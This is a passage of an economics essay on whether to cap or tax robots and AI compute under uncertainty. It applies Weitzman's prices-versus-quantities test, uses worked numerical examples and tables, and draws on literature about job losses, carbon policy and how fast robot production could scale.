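So far the government has known exactly how harmful robots are, which no real government does. In the first example, firms might value robots just as expected, but the first robot might do $36,000 or $4,000 of harm instead of $20,000. The best number of robots would then be 40 million if the harm is high or 60 million if it is low.

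The cap still allows 50 million robots. Under the $50,000 tax, firms still buy robots until the next one is worth $50,000, which also happens at 50 million. The loss is $80 billion either way. Adar and Griffin explain that the amount of pollution under a tax depends only on what it costs firms to cut back. Firms don't change their plans when the damage turns out to be worse, because the damage falls on other people and the tax bill stays the same.

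If the government is uncertain about both the value and the harm, and its errors about the two are unrelated, the error about harm adds $80 billion to both losses. The loss is then $160 billion under the cap and $108.8 billion under the tax, so the tax is still better by $51.2 billion. Even if the harm were uncertain by a factor of ten, the comparison would be the same, although the government would be much more likely to choose a bad cap or a bad tax.

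The same reasoning covers uncertainty about how fast the harm rises. If h is equally likely to be 0 or 1.2, the government should use the average, 0.6, and it gets the same cap, tax and difference between them as if h were known to be 0.6. A small chance of a sudden jump in harm at some threshold can raise that average a lot, so uncertainty about harm matters when it changes how steeply the government expects harm to rise. The comparison also changes if the surprises are linked, for instance if robots are most dangerous in the same circumstances that make them most useful.

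A government needs to estimate the damage done by one more robot whether it sets a tax or a cap of 50 million. People often object to taxing a harm because the tax should equal that damage, which is hard to estimate. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) includes this objection in its list of counterarguments, and suggests that officials who are unsure could deliberately set the tax too low and still collect revenue. In the example, a tax of $40,000 would add 10 million robots on average and raise the average loss by $80 billion, so setting the tax too low does little damage only if the harm is smaller than the best estimate.

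Kaplow and Shavell (2002), in *On the Superiority of Corrective Taxes to Quantity Regulation*, also reject the idea that uncertain harm favours a cap. They suspect people believe it because a fixed number seems to protect better against a very large harm. A cap of 50 million robots protects better than a tax meant to lead to the same number only when robots turn out to be worth more to firms than the government expected, so that firms buy more than 50 million under the tax. Whether that protection is worth having depends on the two slopes.

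### What the model leaves out

The formula is exact for straight lines, which Weitzman used as an approximation that works when surprises are small. Surprises about robots may be large. In the steep example, suppose every robot turns out to be worth $30,000 less than expected. With straight lines, firms facing an $80,000 tax would own minus 10 million robots. In fact they would own none. The formula puts the loss at more than $1 trillion, but the true loss is $312.5 billion, because owning none is only 12.5 million robots short of the best number. Large surprises can therefore make the formula exaggerate the danger of a tax, at least when robots turn out to be worth less than expected.

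The choice between a cap and a tax depends on the slopes alone only if the surprise also adds the same amount to the value of every robot. A software breakthrough might instead raise each robot's value by, say, 20%, which is worth more to the firms that already gain the most. Adar and Griffin found that the choice then depends on the slopes and on other factors, including how likely surprises of each size are.

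This comparison assumes that everything happens in one period and that the government can set the rule only once. Weitzman recognised that the result depends heavily on this assumption. If officials could adjust the rule continually and firms responded at once, he wrote, the choice would depend on other considerations. The government could also discover its error under either policy. If it saw 66 million robots under a $50,000 tax, it could work out that robots are worth $16,000 more than expected and raise the tax to $56,000. If permits sold for $66,000 under a cap, it could work out the same thing and raise the cap to 60 million. How much the initial choice matters then depends on the damage done before the government acts.

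*Prices or Quantities Dominate Banking and Borrowing* (Weitzman, 2018) considers a rule that lasts perhaps five to ten years, and it leaves out long-lived equipment, long-term innovation and harm that builds up over time. Those omissions are serious for machines that last for years and help to make more machines. At its latest growth rate, the world's computing power would increase more than a hundredfold in five years.

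The model also assumes that everyone complies. Weitzman set aside monitoring, enforcement, politics and law, though he knew that they could decide the choice between a cap and a tax. His example was pollution that seeps from open-pit mines into nearby water. An inspector can hardly measure the seepage, so a charge for each unit would be hard to collect, but the inspector can easily check whether the mine has installed the required equipment. A cap and a tax on robots would both need a register of robots, so enforcement is a weaker reason to choose between them, except when one government has to check another's compliance.

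Weitzman's original model has one government, while Plan A has at least two. *Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions* (Weitzman 2019) extends the model to several governments that each respond strategically to the others. If their uncertainties are independent, each should apply the original test to its own slopes. But those slopes include only the harm that the government counts. If most of the danger from a country's robots falls on foreigners, the harm that the country counts may rise slowly even though the harm to the world rises steeply. The country would then choose a tax where a cap would be better for the world.

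### A tax that rises with the number of robots

Kaplow and Shavell accept Weitzman's calculation but point out that the cap beat the tax in the steep example only because the tax was a single fixed rate. Suppose the government charged $20,000 per robot, plus another $3,000 per robot for every million robots in existence, so that the charge always equalled the harm done by one more robot. If robots were worth $16,000 more than expected, firms would stop at 24 million, when the charge reached $92,000. If robots were worth $16,000 less than expected, firms would stop at 16 million, when the charge reached $68,000. Both quantities are optimal, so the loss is zero.

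The government would also need to know less to set a charge that follows the harm, because it would have to estimate only the harm. To choose the best single rate or the best cap, it must also estimate what firms will pay for robots. Kaplow and Shavell show that when the harm is uncertain, the charge should follow the average of what officials think it might be. They prove that this does better than any cap, assuming that surprises about harm are unrelated to surprises about costs. A cap is an extreme case of such a charge, set at zero up to the limit and prohibitively high beyond it.

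Weitzman had already admitted in 1974 that there was no good reason in principle to consider only a fixed price and a fixed quantity. He chose them because they are "simple messages, easily comprehended, traditionally employed, and frequently contrasted", and because more complicated rules are harder to write and understand. Kaplow and Shavell reply that taxpayers already cope with an income tax whose rate rises with income.

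They are clearly right about a single polluting firm, but they acknowledge a difficulty with thousands of buyers. The right charge depends on how many robots everyone buys, and a hotel that orders a robot in March doesn't know what the total will be in December. The government could count registrations and publish the current charge every week. It could also sell extra permits at a rising price, which would have the same effect. But the number of robots would still depend on what firms were willing to pay, which would be a drawback in a deal between the US and China.

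Kang (2026), in *Prices vs. Quantities*, gives a more general defence of caps. In his model, the government can choose any schedule of charges, including one that rises, so Kaplow and Shavell's objection doesn't apply. The government knows the average harm and how much the costs of a limit might vary, but not how the two are related, and it judges each policy by its worst possible outcome. Kang proves that the government should fix the quantity. Under any charge that lets the number of robots vary, firms own the most robots when robots are most valuable, and in the worst case that is also when each one is most harmful. The result holds even though the model assumes that an extra robot does the same harm however many there already are, a case in which Weitzman's formula always favours the tax.

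The government in Kang's model is extremely cautious. It allows for the possibility that almost all the harm occurs when firms own the most robots, without considering how likely that is. Kang finds that if the government knew robots were less harmful when they were more valuable, it should choose a flat tax equal to the average harm. Someone worried about unemployment will probably want to weigh the likely outcomes, as Weitzman did, while someone who fears losing control of AI may think it right to plan for the worst case.

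## How steeply does the harm rise as robots and compute multiply?

Choosing between a cap and a tax requires an estimate of how steeply the harm from each additional robot or unit of compute rises as their number grows, which is different from how large the total harm is. If each of 100 million robots did $100,000 of harm, the total would be $10 trillion, but the slope would be zero because each added robot would do the same harm as the last. No one seems to have measured this slope for either robots or compute. There is a good estimate of how many jobs a robot replaced in the past, but the rest of the evidence comes from models of automation and guesses about the level at which a catastrophe might begin.

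### Jobs per robot

In *Robots and Jobs* (2020), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo compared American areas that were more and less exposed to industrial robots after 1990. They found that one more robot per thousand workers lowers the share of the population in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%. Before 1990 the most exposed areas had followed the same trends as the others, which makes it more likely that robots caused the losses.

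With about 60% of the population in work, those 0.2 points amount to about 3.3 jobs lost per robot, which matches the figure for manufacturing robots in *Should we tax robots?* (Dizikes, 2022). According to an MIT Sloan article, the total is about 400,000 jobs, with larger effects in the areas that installed the robots. At 3.3 jobs each, about 120,000 robots would account for that total. Plan A's cap of 80 million American robots in 2032 is more than 600 times as many robots.

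The number of jobs lost per robot must fall from 3.3 at some point before the country reaches 80 million robots. The United States has roughly 165 million workers, so at that rate 50 million robots would put all of them out of work, and the other 30 million would have nobody to replace. Meanwhile, the harm per lost job probably rises. The first person laid off in a town may find work within weeks, while the ten-thousandth competes with everyone laid off before and makes the search harder for all of them. The marginal harm of a robot is the number of jobs it eliminates times the harm per lost job, so it could rise for a while and then fall.

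The harm per lost job also depends on how fast the layoffs come. The AI company Anthropic takes this view in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which proposes different responses for different levels of unemployment. At 10% unemployment, its priority is expanded unemployment insurance. It recommends that governments consider the pace of AI's rollout, including incentives for firms to displace workers gradually, only if AI becomes a general substitute for human labour.

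*Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake*, from the Washington think tank ITIF, calls mass unemployment extraordinarily unlikely and estimates that at most 8% of jobs are at high risk of automation. It adds that technological change has never led to a sustained fall in the demand for labour. If that remains true, the harm to jobs is small and barely rises as robots and compute multiply, and a government worried only about jobs needs a light limit or none. But ITIF's argument relies on a period in which labour's share of income fell by about 0.1% a year. Robots and computing power might double every year, and nothing similar happened in that period.

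### Robot taxes that shrink as robots spread

Wages give a second way to estimate the harm. In the 2019 version of *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, Costinot and Werning asked how much a government that already has an income tax should tax robots. They showed that the government mainly needs to know how robots change wages at each level of the income distribution, and doesn't need to know which tasks the robots took over. Using Acemoglu and Restrepo's evidence, they calculated a robot tax of 1% to 3.7%. The same method gave a tariff on Chinese imports of only 0.03% to 0.11%. Imports and robots had similar effects on wages, but robots were a much smaller part of the economy, so each dollar spent on them did more damage.

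Costinot and Werning also modelled a simple economy in which cheaper robots increase inequality and the government cares only about the worst-off. In that economy, the best tax falls as robots improve. Costinot told Dizikes that once an economy is full of robots, the marginal one "matters less and less for inequality". Each additional robot would then do less harm than the one before, which strengthens the case for a tax over a cap. Suppose that in the earlier example, with its surprises of $16,000, each additional million robots lowered the harm from the next robot by $200 instead of raising it by $600. The tax's advantage over the cap would triple, from $51.2 billion to $153.6 billion.

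Rebelo, Teles and Guerreiro (2017), in *Should Robots Be Taxed?*, also find that the best robot tax falls over time. Workers in their model choose between routine and non-routine jobs before they start work and can never switch. The best tax is 5.1% in the decade starting in 2018, 2.2% in the second decade, 0.6% in the third, and zero after that, by which time everyone who chose a routine job before the policy began has retired.

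A robot tax is useful because the government can't base income tax on whether someone is a routine worker. If it is generous to people on a routine worker's income, highly paid workers can earn that income by working fewer hours and collect the same help. A robot tax narrows the gap in wages before tax, which makes this less tempting and allows the government to be more generous. Automation raises total tax revenue in the model, so Gates's revenue argument for a robot tax doesn't apply.

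These results are reassuring about slow automation. In the model of Rebelo and colleagues, a period lasts ten years and robots wear out completely within it. If robots doubled every year, their number would grow about a thousandfold in one period, and nearly all of the change would fall on people who had already chosen their jobs. Costinot and Werning's percentages rest on data from a time when robots were rare. Both sets of figures also measure only inequality and leave out unemployment benefits, ruined towns and loss of control.

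### Cheaper AI and better AI

In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), automation does harm because laid-off workers are also customers. Suppose ten firms sell to the same public. A task costs $50,000 a year with a person and $15,000 with AI, so a firm saves $35,000 by automating it. The person who loses the job recovers 30% of the lost income and would have spent half of the rest on these firms' products, so the ten firms together lose $17,500 in sales. The firm that automated the task loses a tenth of this, $1,750, and its rivals lose the other $15,750.

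Each automated task harms rivals by $15,750, however many tasks the firms have already automated, so the harm per task does not rise. Suppose also that fitting AI into the work costs nothing for the easiest task and rises evenly to $70,000 for the hardest. Left alone, the firms would automate 47.5% of their tasks. If they could all commit to maximizing their combined profits, they would automate 25%. A tax of $15,750 on each automated task would bring them down to that level.

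If AI then turns out to be $7,000 a task cheaper than expected, the best share rises to 35%. The taxed firms choose that share, while a cap of 25% would needlessly hold them below it. This is Weitzman's result for flat harm.

But the surprise might be that AI gets more done per task than a person would. A firm that automates more than its rivals then has more to sell and takes a larger share of the market. Suppose this is worth $7,000 per task to the firm. Customers have no more money to spend, so the $7,000 comes out of its rivals' sales. The taxed firms again automate 35% of their tasks, but the best share is still 25%, and a cap of 25% would have been exactly right. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas call this a Red Queen effect, because every firm automates more but none gets ahead. They conclude that better AI calls for a higher tax. They compare six remedies, which don't include a cap, and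 find that only a tax on automation fully works.

The 25% could be too high or too low. It includes only profits, so a government that also cared about workers' incomes would want less automation. It also leaves out the gain from better AI making goods cheaper, as the two economists point out, and including that gain would justify more automation.

The harm may also rise as layoffs spread. If displaced workers recover 70% of their income when few people are looking for work, the firms lose $7,500 in sales per task. If recovery drops to 30% when many are looking, they lose $17,500. Marginal harm rises faster than that, because each new layoff also makes it harder for people already out of work to find a job. Layoffs in one industry would also reduce spending in others, which the model leaves out because it has only one industry. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas expect recovery to improve in time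 as people retrain, and the tax to shrink with it. How steeply the harm rises therefore depends on whether retraining keeps pace with automation.

### The objection that machines are inputs

Economists who object to taxing compute because nearly every industry will need it are relying on a theorem that also applies to robots. In 1971 Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees proved that a government with enough other taxes shouldn't tax the goods that firms buy for production. Suppose a firm can use a machine to do a job for $60,000 a year, or hire a person for $80,000, which is what that person could earn elsewhere. If the government puts a $30,000 tax on the machine, the firm hires the person. The government collects nothing, and the economy gives up $80,000 of other work to save $60,000 of machinery. A tax on the finished product would have raised money without changing which one the firm chooses.

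Korinek and Lockwood (2026) apply the theorem to current proposals in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*. They would tax AI services bought by consumers but not by businesses, and would avoid taxing chips and robots for now. In *The future of tax policy* (2026), they compare a compute tax to taxing steel during the industrial revolution. Their advice changes for a distant stage in which AI systems own most capital and spend the income from it on their own purposes. A tax on human consumption would then miss most of the economy, so they would tax the AI systems' capital directly at the rate at which people discount the future, about 4%.

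In *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea* (Economic Forces, 2026), the economist Brian Albrecht argues that the tax would raise costs for drug companies, weather services and everyone else who uses AI, and that workers would pay for it through lower wages because investors can put their money elsewhere. He quotes Restrepo, who helped estimate the job losses from robots but still asks of these uses, "Why do you want to increase the cost of all of that?" ITIF makes a similar complaint and adds that American productivity badly needs help from AI, since official projections have it growing only 1.4% a year to 2035.

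This argument is much stronger against taxing machines to raise money than against limiting them to prevent harm. If the machine in the example did $30,000 of damage to outsiders, the tax would correct the firm's decision. Korinek and Lockwood accept this, and include taxing harms to outsiders among the standard lessons of tax theory. They say in a footnote that they leave out taxes meant to change behaviour, including those aimed at social harms or existential risk from AI.

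The theorem's conclusion about inequality also depends on a government that can tax every kind of worker at a different rate, even when two of them earn the same income. No real government can do this, which is why both Costinot and Werning, and Rebelo and colleagues, arrive at a positive robot tax. Korinek and Lockwood describe another exception, from Korinek's work with the economist Joseph Stiglitz. When it is costly to redistribute income, a tax on machines that replace workers can push inventors towards machines that help workers, though this stops working once labour has lost most of its value.

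The comparison with steel is also less reassuring than it seems. Irwin, Wu and Barez point out in *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) that wages stagnated for 40 years during the first industrial revolution. The US tax system also already favours machines. Albrecht cites Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford, who notes that a company with 1,000 workers pays more tax than one that earns the same revenue with 1,000 machines. Albrecht would fix that before taxing compute, and cutting payroll taxes would narrow the gap without making machines more expensive.

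The objection, however strong it is, applies to a cap as much as to a tax. In the earlier example, a cap of 50 million robots makes a permit cost $50,000, so a firm hires the more expensive person just as it would under a $50,000 tax. Giving the permits away doesn't change this, because a firm that uses a permit gives up the chance to sell it. Albrecht himself describes a ban on data centres as an extreme tax on compute. A cap may even distort production more, since firms have to plan around an uncertain permit price.

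Albrecht suggests that compute may benefit outsiders, because producers learn to make cheaper chips and other firms invent new uses for them. He admits that Nvidia may capture most of the learning, and he doubts that anyone knows how to set a subsidy. Such benefits would still affect the slope, because they probably shrink as an industry matures. Suppose every robot does $50,000 of harm, and the first also brings outsiders $30,000 of benefits, which fall evenly to zero by the 60-millionth. The net harm per robot then rises from $20,000 to $50,000, or by $500 for each additional million robots, even though the harm itself is constant. That slope is gentle compared with a value that falls by $1,000 per million robots, but it would be steep for general-purpose robots whose value falls by only $250.

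### A disaster at an unknown point

The harm from losing control of AI could rise differently from the harm to jobs. There might be a number of robots beyond which people could no longer switch them all off. Suppose that exceeding this number would do $10 trillion of damage and that nobody knows what the number is. A government deciding in advance has to use the expected marginal harm, which is $10 trillion multiplied by the chance that the next robot exceeds the limit.

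Suppose passing a certain number of robots triggers $10 trillion of harm. If that number is equally likely to be anywhere between 20 million and 120 million, each robot in that range has a one in 100 million chance of triggering the harm, so its expected harm is $100,000. If the number is instead equally likely to be anywhere between 45 million and 55 million, the chance is one in 10 million. Expected harm is then zero for each of the first 45 million robots and $1 million for each of the next 10 million.

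Suppose the first robot is worth $150,000, the value falls by $1,000 with each additional million robots, and surprises are $16,000, as before. In the wide-range case, the government would choose a cap of 50 million or a tax of $100,000. After a surprise, the best number is 66 million or 34 million. The tax leads to exactly the best number both times, while the cap loses $128 billion.

With the narrow range, the best number of robots is 45 million whatever the surprise, because one more would be worth at most $121,000 and do $1 million of expected harm. A cap of 45 million achieves this. A tax of $105,000 would lead to 45 million robots on average, but a good surprise would raise the number to 61 million and make the disaster certain. To prevent that, the government would have to charge $121,000. Firms would then own either 45 million or 13 million robots, depending on the surprise, and the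 missing robots would cost society about $1.7 trillion on average.

So the less a government knows about where the danger begins, the better a tax looks, but only if the damage is small enough to make entering the dangerous range worthwhile. If the damage were $100 trillion, a little less than the world produces in a year, each robot in the wide range would also do $1 million of expected harm. The best policy would then be to stop at 20 million robots, and a cap does that better than a tax. People who fear human extinction would put the damage far higher than $100 trillion, so they should prefer a cap even if they have only a vague idea of where the danger begins.

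Treating every point in the range as equally likely is also odd. If 70 million robots is the likeliest point and likelihood falls with distance from it, expected marginal harm rises up to 70 million and falls after that. On that view, expected marginal harm is only starting to rise, because the world has just a few million robots.

The point at which more compute becomes dangerous may depend less on the world's total than on how much one developer can gather for a single training run. A chip in a hospital would then add almost no danger until somebody could combine it with many others. Power grids also have a threshold, but engineers know roughly where it is. A new data centre does its neighbours little harm while the grid has spare capacity and a great deal when the grid is nearly full, so how steeply the harm rises depends on the local grid. Military breakout depends on the gap between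 countries, so the harm from an extra robot depends on who owns it and how many robots their rivals have.

### Surprises that come together

The calculations with Weitzman's formula have treated surprises about a robot's value as unrelated to surprises about the harm it does. *Correlated Uncertainty and Policy Instrument Choice* (Stavins, 1996) examines the case in which they are related.

Under a tax, a surprise θ in the value of robots adds θ/v robots. If the same event makes every robot do ε (epsilon) more harm than expected, these extra robots do εθ/v of unexpected harm. A cap would have kept them out. On average, this extra harm equals the covariance of θ and ε, a measure of how strongly they move together, divided by v. The formula becomes

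advantage of the tax over the cap = σ²(v − h)/(2v²) − cov/v

When the covariance is zero, the last term disappears and doubt about the harm doesn't affect the choice, as Adar and Griffin found.

In the original example, where the first robot is worth $100,000, suppose the harm per robot can also turn out $16,000 higher or lower than expected, and that it moves in the same direction as the value three times out of four. The covariance is then 128.

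| What turns out | Chance | Best number | Number under the tax | Loss under the cap | Loss under the tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value and harm both higher | 3 in 8 | 50 million | 66 million | none | $204.8 billion |
| Value and harm both lower | 3 in 8 | 50 million | 34 million | none | $204.8 billion |
| Value higher, harm lower | 1 in 8 | 70 million | 66 million | $320 billion | $12.8 billion |
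| Value lower, harm higher | 1 in 8 | 30 million | 34 million | $320 billion | $12.8 billion |

The average loss is $80 billion under the cap and $156.8 billion under the tax, so the tax is now worse by $76.8 billion. It was better by $51.2 billion when the surprises were unrelated. When robots turn out to be both more useful and more harmful, firms want more of them, but the number the government originally chose is still best for society.

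The tax's lead disappears once the two surprises go the same way 60% of the time, which is much less than three times out of four. Pure chance would give 50%. A government could therefore be less cautious than Kang's, which assumes the worst possible link between value and harm, and still end up with a cap.

There are good reasons to expect such a link for AI. A robot that can plan its own work, repair other robots and run for weeks without a supervisor is worth more to its owner, and the same abilities would make it harder to stop. Much of what a firm gains from a robot is the wages it no longer pays, so a robot that replaces four workers instead of two saves the firm more money and does more harm to the town. The link may be stronger for compute, because better software lets every existing chip do more useful work, such as designing drugs, and more harmful work, such as designing attacks,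 while the number of chips stays the same.

Other surprises have no such effect, or the opposite one. If robots become cheaper to build, firms gain more from each one, but each one does the same harm. A breakthrough in making robots obey would raise their value and reduce the danger. An economic boom would also make robots worth more, while making it easier for the workers they replace to find other jobs. In these cases the covariance is zero or negative, which strengthens the case for a tax.

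Whether a cap or a tax is better depends on which surprises are likely to be largest. Suppose some of the variance in robots' value comes from abilities that raise their harm by as much as their value, and the rest comes from the cost of building them. In the original example, a cap is better if abilities account for more than a fifth of the variance. Where the harm is flat, as it roughly is for job losses in Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model, a cap is better only if abilities account for more than half. So a cap looks better if we expect AI to advance mainly in what it can do, and a tax looks better if we expect it mainly to get cheaper.

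## Does the usual case for taxing carbon carry over to machines that multiply every year?

Economists who apply Weitzman's test to carbon dioxide mostly conclude that a tax is better than a cap, because the harm depends on the total carbon in the air, which one year's emissions barely change. The danger of losing control of robots and compute also depends on their total stock, but that stock could change enormously within a year.

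### Why one year of carbon hardly matters

In 1990 the air held about 800 billion tons of carbon and people were adding about 6 billion tons a year, or 0.75%, according to *Taxes and quotas for a stock pollutant with multiplicative uncertainty* (Hoel and Karp, 2001). If a government misjudges how firms will respond to a carbon tax and they emit 30% more than it wanted, the stock ends the year about 0.2% above the plan. The harm done by each additional ton is therefore almost the same as planned, and this holds for any mistake that could be made in one year.

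For carbon, the cost of cutting another ton rises much faster than the harm from emitting another ton. Newell and Pizer (1998), in *Regulating Stock Externalities Under Uncertainty*, estimated both slopes in 1998 dollars. If firms have to cut another billion tons in a year, the cost of cutting the next ton rises by about $160. If they emit another billion tons, the yearly harm from the next ton rises by less than a tenth of a cent. Carbon stays in the air for a long time, so Newell and Pizer also count the harm in later years, discounted at 5% a year, which raises that figure about 25-fold, to roughly two cents. For a cap to do as well as a tax, harm would have to rise 7,300 times as steeply as they estimated if the policy lasted one year, or 360 times as steeply if it were fixed for 40 years.

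Hoel and Karp reached the same conclusion with a different kind of uncertainty, in which the government doesn't know how quickly the cost of cutting emissions rises. Even when they assumed that doubling the carbon in the air reduced annual world output by 30%, a tax was better than a cap until the stock of atmospheric carbon passed about 1,350 billion tons. They expected a cap to be better if the private value of emitting hardly fell from one ton to the next, which is implausible for carbon but may be true of robots.

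### A stock that quadruples in a year

If the number of robots grows fourfold in a year, as Plan A's caps would allow, three quarters of the robots at the end of the year are new. Suppose a government starts with 10 million robots and sets a tax meant to bring the total to 40 million by the end of the year. If firms buy 30% more new robots than it expected, the year ends with 49 million, which is 22.5% above the target. That error is about a hundred times as large as the one for carbon, in percentage terms. If harm rises by $600 with each additional million robots, as in the original example, the next robot does $5,400 more harm than the government planned for.

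Newell and Pizer found that a tax is better for most stock pollutants if the best policy cuts emissions by less than about 40%. One exception is stocks smaller than 20 times the yearly flow. The carbon people have added to the air is about 34 times the yearly flow. The stock of industrial robots, which is growing only 9% a year, is about eight times the flow. At the latest growth rate, firms add more computing power in a year than they had when the year began. A second exception is when the slope of harm grows more than 10% a year faster than the slope of costs, which could happen if robots and AI systems became much more capable each year.

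Fast growth makes mistakes easier to correct. If the government wanted the stock to quadruple again, to 160 million, it could aim for 111 million new robots in the second year instead of 120 million, and the overshoot would last only a year. But the correction would come too late if the extra 9 million robots had already taken the stock past the point where people could switch them off.

Machines would differ from carbon even if they multiplied slowly. A power station benefits from a ton of emissions only in the year it burns the fuel, and it needs to emit more the next year. The value of another ton therefore depends on how much firms emit that year, while its harm depends on a stock built up over many decades. As a year's emissions rise, the value of another ton falls faster than its harm rises. A robot keeps working year after year, so another one is worth less the more robots firms already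 have. Its value and harm both change with the stock of robots, and either could change faster.

Job losses depend on how quickly new robots arrive, and a large existing stock doesn't dilute that damage, so we also can't infer from carbon that the harm is flat.

### Surprises that last

*Taxes Versus Quantities Reassessed* (Karp and Traeger 2018) argues that the case for taxing carbon is weaker than most economists think. An unexpected invention that makes emissions cheaper to avoid lowers the cost of cutting them this year and also lowers emissions in later years. With less carbon in the air in those years, a ton emitted today does less harm over its lifetime. The invention therefore reduces both the private value of emitting and the harm, which favours a cap. Surprises that shift the private value and the harm of robots together also favour a cap.

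Karp and Traeger measure this effect with φ (phi), the change in marginal harm for each dollar of change in marginal value. In the notation used for robots, a tax is better only if

h/v < 1 − 2φ

When φ is zero, this is Weitzman's rule. In the original example, h/v is 0.6, so a cap is better once φ exceeds 0.2. For example, a cap is better if a surprise that raises the value of a robot by $16,000 also raises its harm by more than $3,200.

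The effect is larger when a new technology spreads slowly. Few firms use it in the first year, so the private value of emitting changes little at first, but emissions change a lot later. Karp and Traeger find that either a tax or a cap can be better for carbon, depending on plausible assumptions about how fast technology spreads.

A similar link seems likely for robots. If better software makes robots more valuable, firms will want more of them for years. A robot bought today will then work alongside a larger robot population, and if harm rises with that population, it will do more harm over its life, even if the new software doesn't make any single robot more dangerous. But unlike a ton of carbon, a robot also keeps earning money in later years, so the surprise raises its lifetime value too, and φ could still be small.

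### How fast could robots multiply?

Plan A's fourfold growth is much faster than most estimates. Forethought calculated a doubling time of about a year, but it estimates a few years for the first doublings in the real world. The latest doubling of the world's robots took six years. Solar panels, smartphones and electric cars each doubled about every two years when demand was strong.

Forethought expects growth to accelerate because manufacturers learn to make things more cheaply as they make more of them. Judging by other industries, it expects the number of robots to double between one and five times before their growth rate doubles. Suppose it takes three doublings, and the first three take two years each. The next three then take one year each, and the three after that take six months each, so the number of robots grows 512-fold in ten and a half years. Forethought's estimate of the fastest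 possible doubling time, days or weeks, is far more speculative and relies on an analogy with fruit flies and rats.

The 2026 analysis *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses American data on what 398 industries buy from one another to estimate how fast a fully automated economy could reproduce itself with today's production methods. If labour were free, factories ran around the clock and all output were reinvested, the economy would double in about ten months. The costs of robots and compute, scarcer minerals and fuel, and construction delays lengthen this to 1.2 years, or about 2.2 years if people also consume part of the output. At the 2.2-year pace, machines built during a year would make up about 27% of the stock at the end of it, compared with 0.75% for carbon.

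The analysis assumes that machines can already do every job. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, study the years before machines reach that point and assume that ordinary engineers and workers build the robots. They estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025 and that output was doubling every six months from a tiny base. The tightest limit is the supply of precision reducers, the gears that let a small motor lift a heavy limb. The world makes enough of them for about 500,000 humanoids a year, if none go to other uses. A new factory takes six to nine months to build in China when cost is not a constraint, and usually two years or more elsewhere.

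If robots became able to do most manual work at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think manufacturers could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. Even 10 million is only an eighth of Plan A's cap of 80 million American robots in 2032. But Denain and Rivière leave out robots that build robots, which Plan A relies on. Production has also grown very fast before. During the Second World War, American tank production grew about 4.5-fold a year and synthetic rubber production about 4.7-fold, until demand ended.

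### How quickly would an extra robot lose value?

The error under a tax also depends on v, the slope of private value. Only v changes in the table. As in the original example, the surprises are $16,000 and harm rises by $600 per million robots. In each row, the cap and the tax are both set to reach the number of robots that would be best without a surprise.

| Fall in value per million robots | Number under the cap | Number under the tax | Average loss under the cap | Average loss under the tax |
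|---|---|---|---|---|
| $250 | 94 million | 30 or 158 million | $151 billion | $867 billion |
| $600 | 67 million | 40 or 93 million | $107 billion | $107 billion |
| $1,000 | 50 million | 34 or 66 million | $80 billion | $29 billion |
| $2,000 | 31 million | 23 or 39 million | $49 billion | $4 billion |

In the first row, a surprise changes the number of robots by 64 million under the tax, while the best change is only about 19 million.

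Value might fall this slowly if general-purpose robots could also build the machines, buildings and vehicles they use. Robots become less useful when they outnumber these things, but if everything grows together, each new robot has as much to work with as the last. Trammell and Korinek, who review economic models of AI, describe this as letting capital "self-replicate".

The value of an extra machine would still fall if production depended on something robots couldn't make, such as land or scarce minerals. Suppose land accounts for a tenth of production costs and all other inputs grow tenfold. If firms can substitute machines for land easily enough that land's share of costs stays at a tenth, an extra machine adds about 21% less output than before. If substitution is harder, so that a 10% rise in land's relative price cuts its relative use by only 5%, an extra machine adds 72% less.

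In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, oil is one limit on growth. Building an economy five times the size of today's would take 2,500 to 3,500 billion barrels, and about 1,500 billion remain. Solar power with batteries could replace oil and gas, but the economy's maximum growth rate would fall from 0.79 to 0.45 a year.

Human work could be another limit. *Past Automation and Future AI* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) describes production as having "weak links", tasks that hold back output however cheap the other tasks become. If machines can build a house but only a person can approve it, a thousand more machines are worth little to a firm waiting for the inspector. According to *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, the economists forecast that output will be 4% higher by 2040, and any explosion in growth may not be visible until after 2100.

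Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, accept that AI's abilities are exploding but still think growth above 10% a year is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They consider 4–5% a more reasonable baseline, and have bet that American growth per person will stay below 15% in every year through 2033. They agree that growth could explode in theory, because machines that replace labour would remove the diminishing returns that normally slow it. In practice, that would require fast automation across the whole economy, continued heavy spending on automated goods, enough buyers for the extra output, AI that automates research, and little damage from cyberattacks.

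If Moll and Imas are right, the value of an extra robot probably falls quickly, and the bottom rows of the table are the better guide. Firms that can't sell more output don't buy many more robots when each one gets a little cheaper or better. An error in the tax rate would then change the number of robots only slightly.

Machines can multiply quickly even when the economy grows slowly. The world's compute tripled during 2025 while the economy grew at an ordinary pace. Firms kept buying chips, perhaps because the value of an extra chip falls slowly, or because better software raised the value of every chip as fast as new supply lowered it. These explanations have opposite implications for a tax, and we can't tell which is right from sales figures alone.

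### When a tax wins and when a cap wins

If harm rises by $600 per million robots and surprises about value don't affect harm, a tax is better than a cap when v is above $600. If every $1 added to a robot's value also adds 25 cents of harm, Karp and Traeger's rule means that v has to be above $1,200. If every $1 adds 50 cents of harm or more, a tax is never better than a cap.

A tax probably suits the first years after robots become widely useful. If a shortage of reducers limits production, stronger demand mostly raises the price of robots that year rather than the number sold. This has the same effect as a high v, so a tax would do little damage even if the government misjudged demand. A cap set above what factories could make would do nothing, and one set below it might be needlessly strict if robots turned out to be very valuable.

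A cap becomes more attractive once robots can build robots, chips, factories and power stations with little human help. A small mistake in the tax could then change the number of robots enormously within a year. If the harm from each additional robot also rises steeply as the total grows, as it might near the point where people could no longer switch the robots off, the argument for taxing carbon no longer applies. If each additional robot does about the same harm, a tax is usually still better, even with very fast growth.

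A government that started with a tax could look for signs that it should switch to a cap. In the example, v is $600 when raising the tax by $1,000 removes about 1.7 million robots. If the same increase removes many more robots than that, the government should consider a cap.

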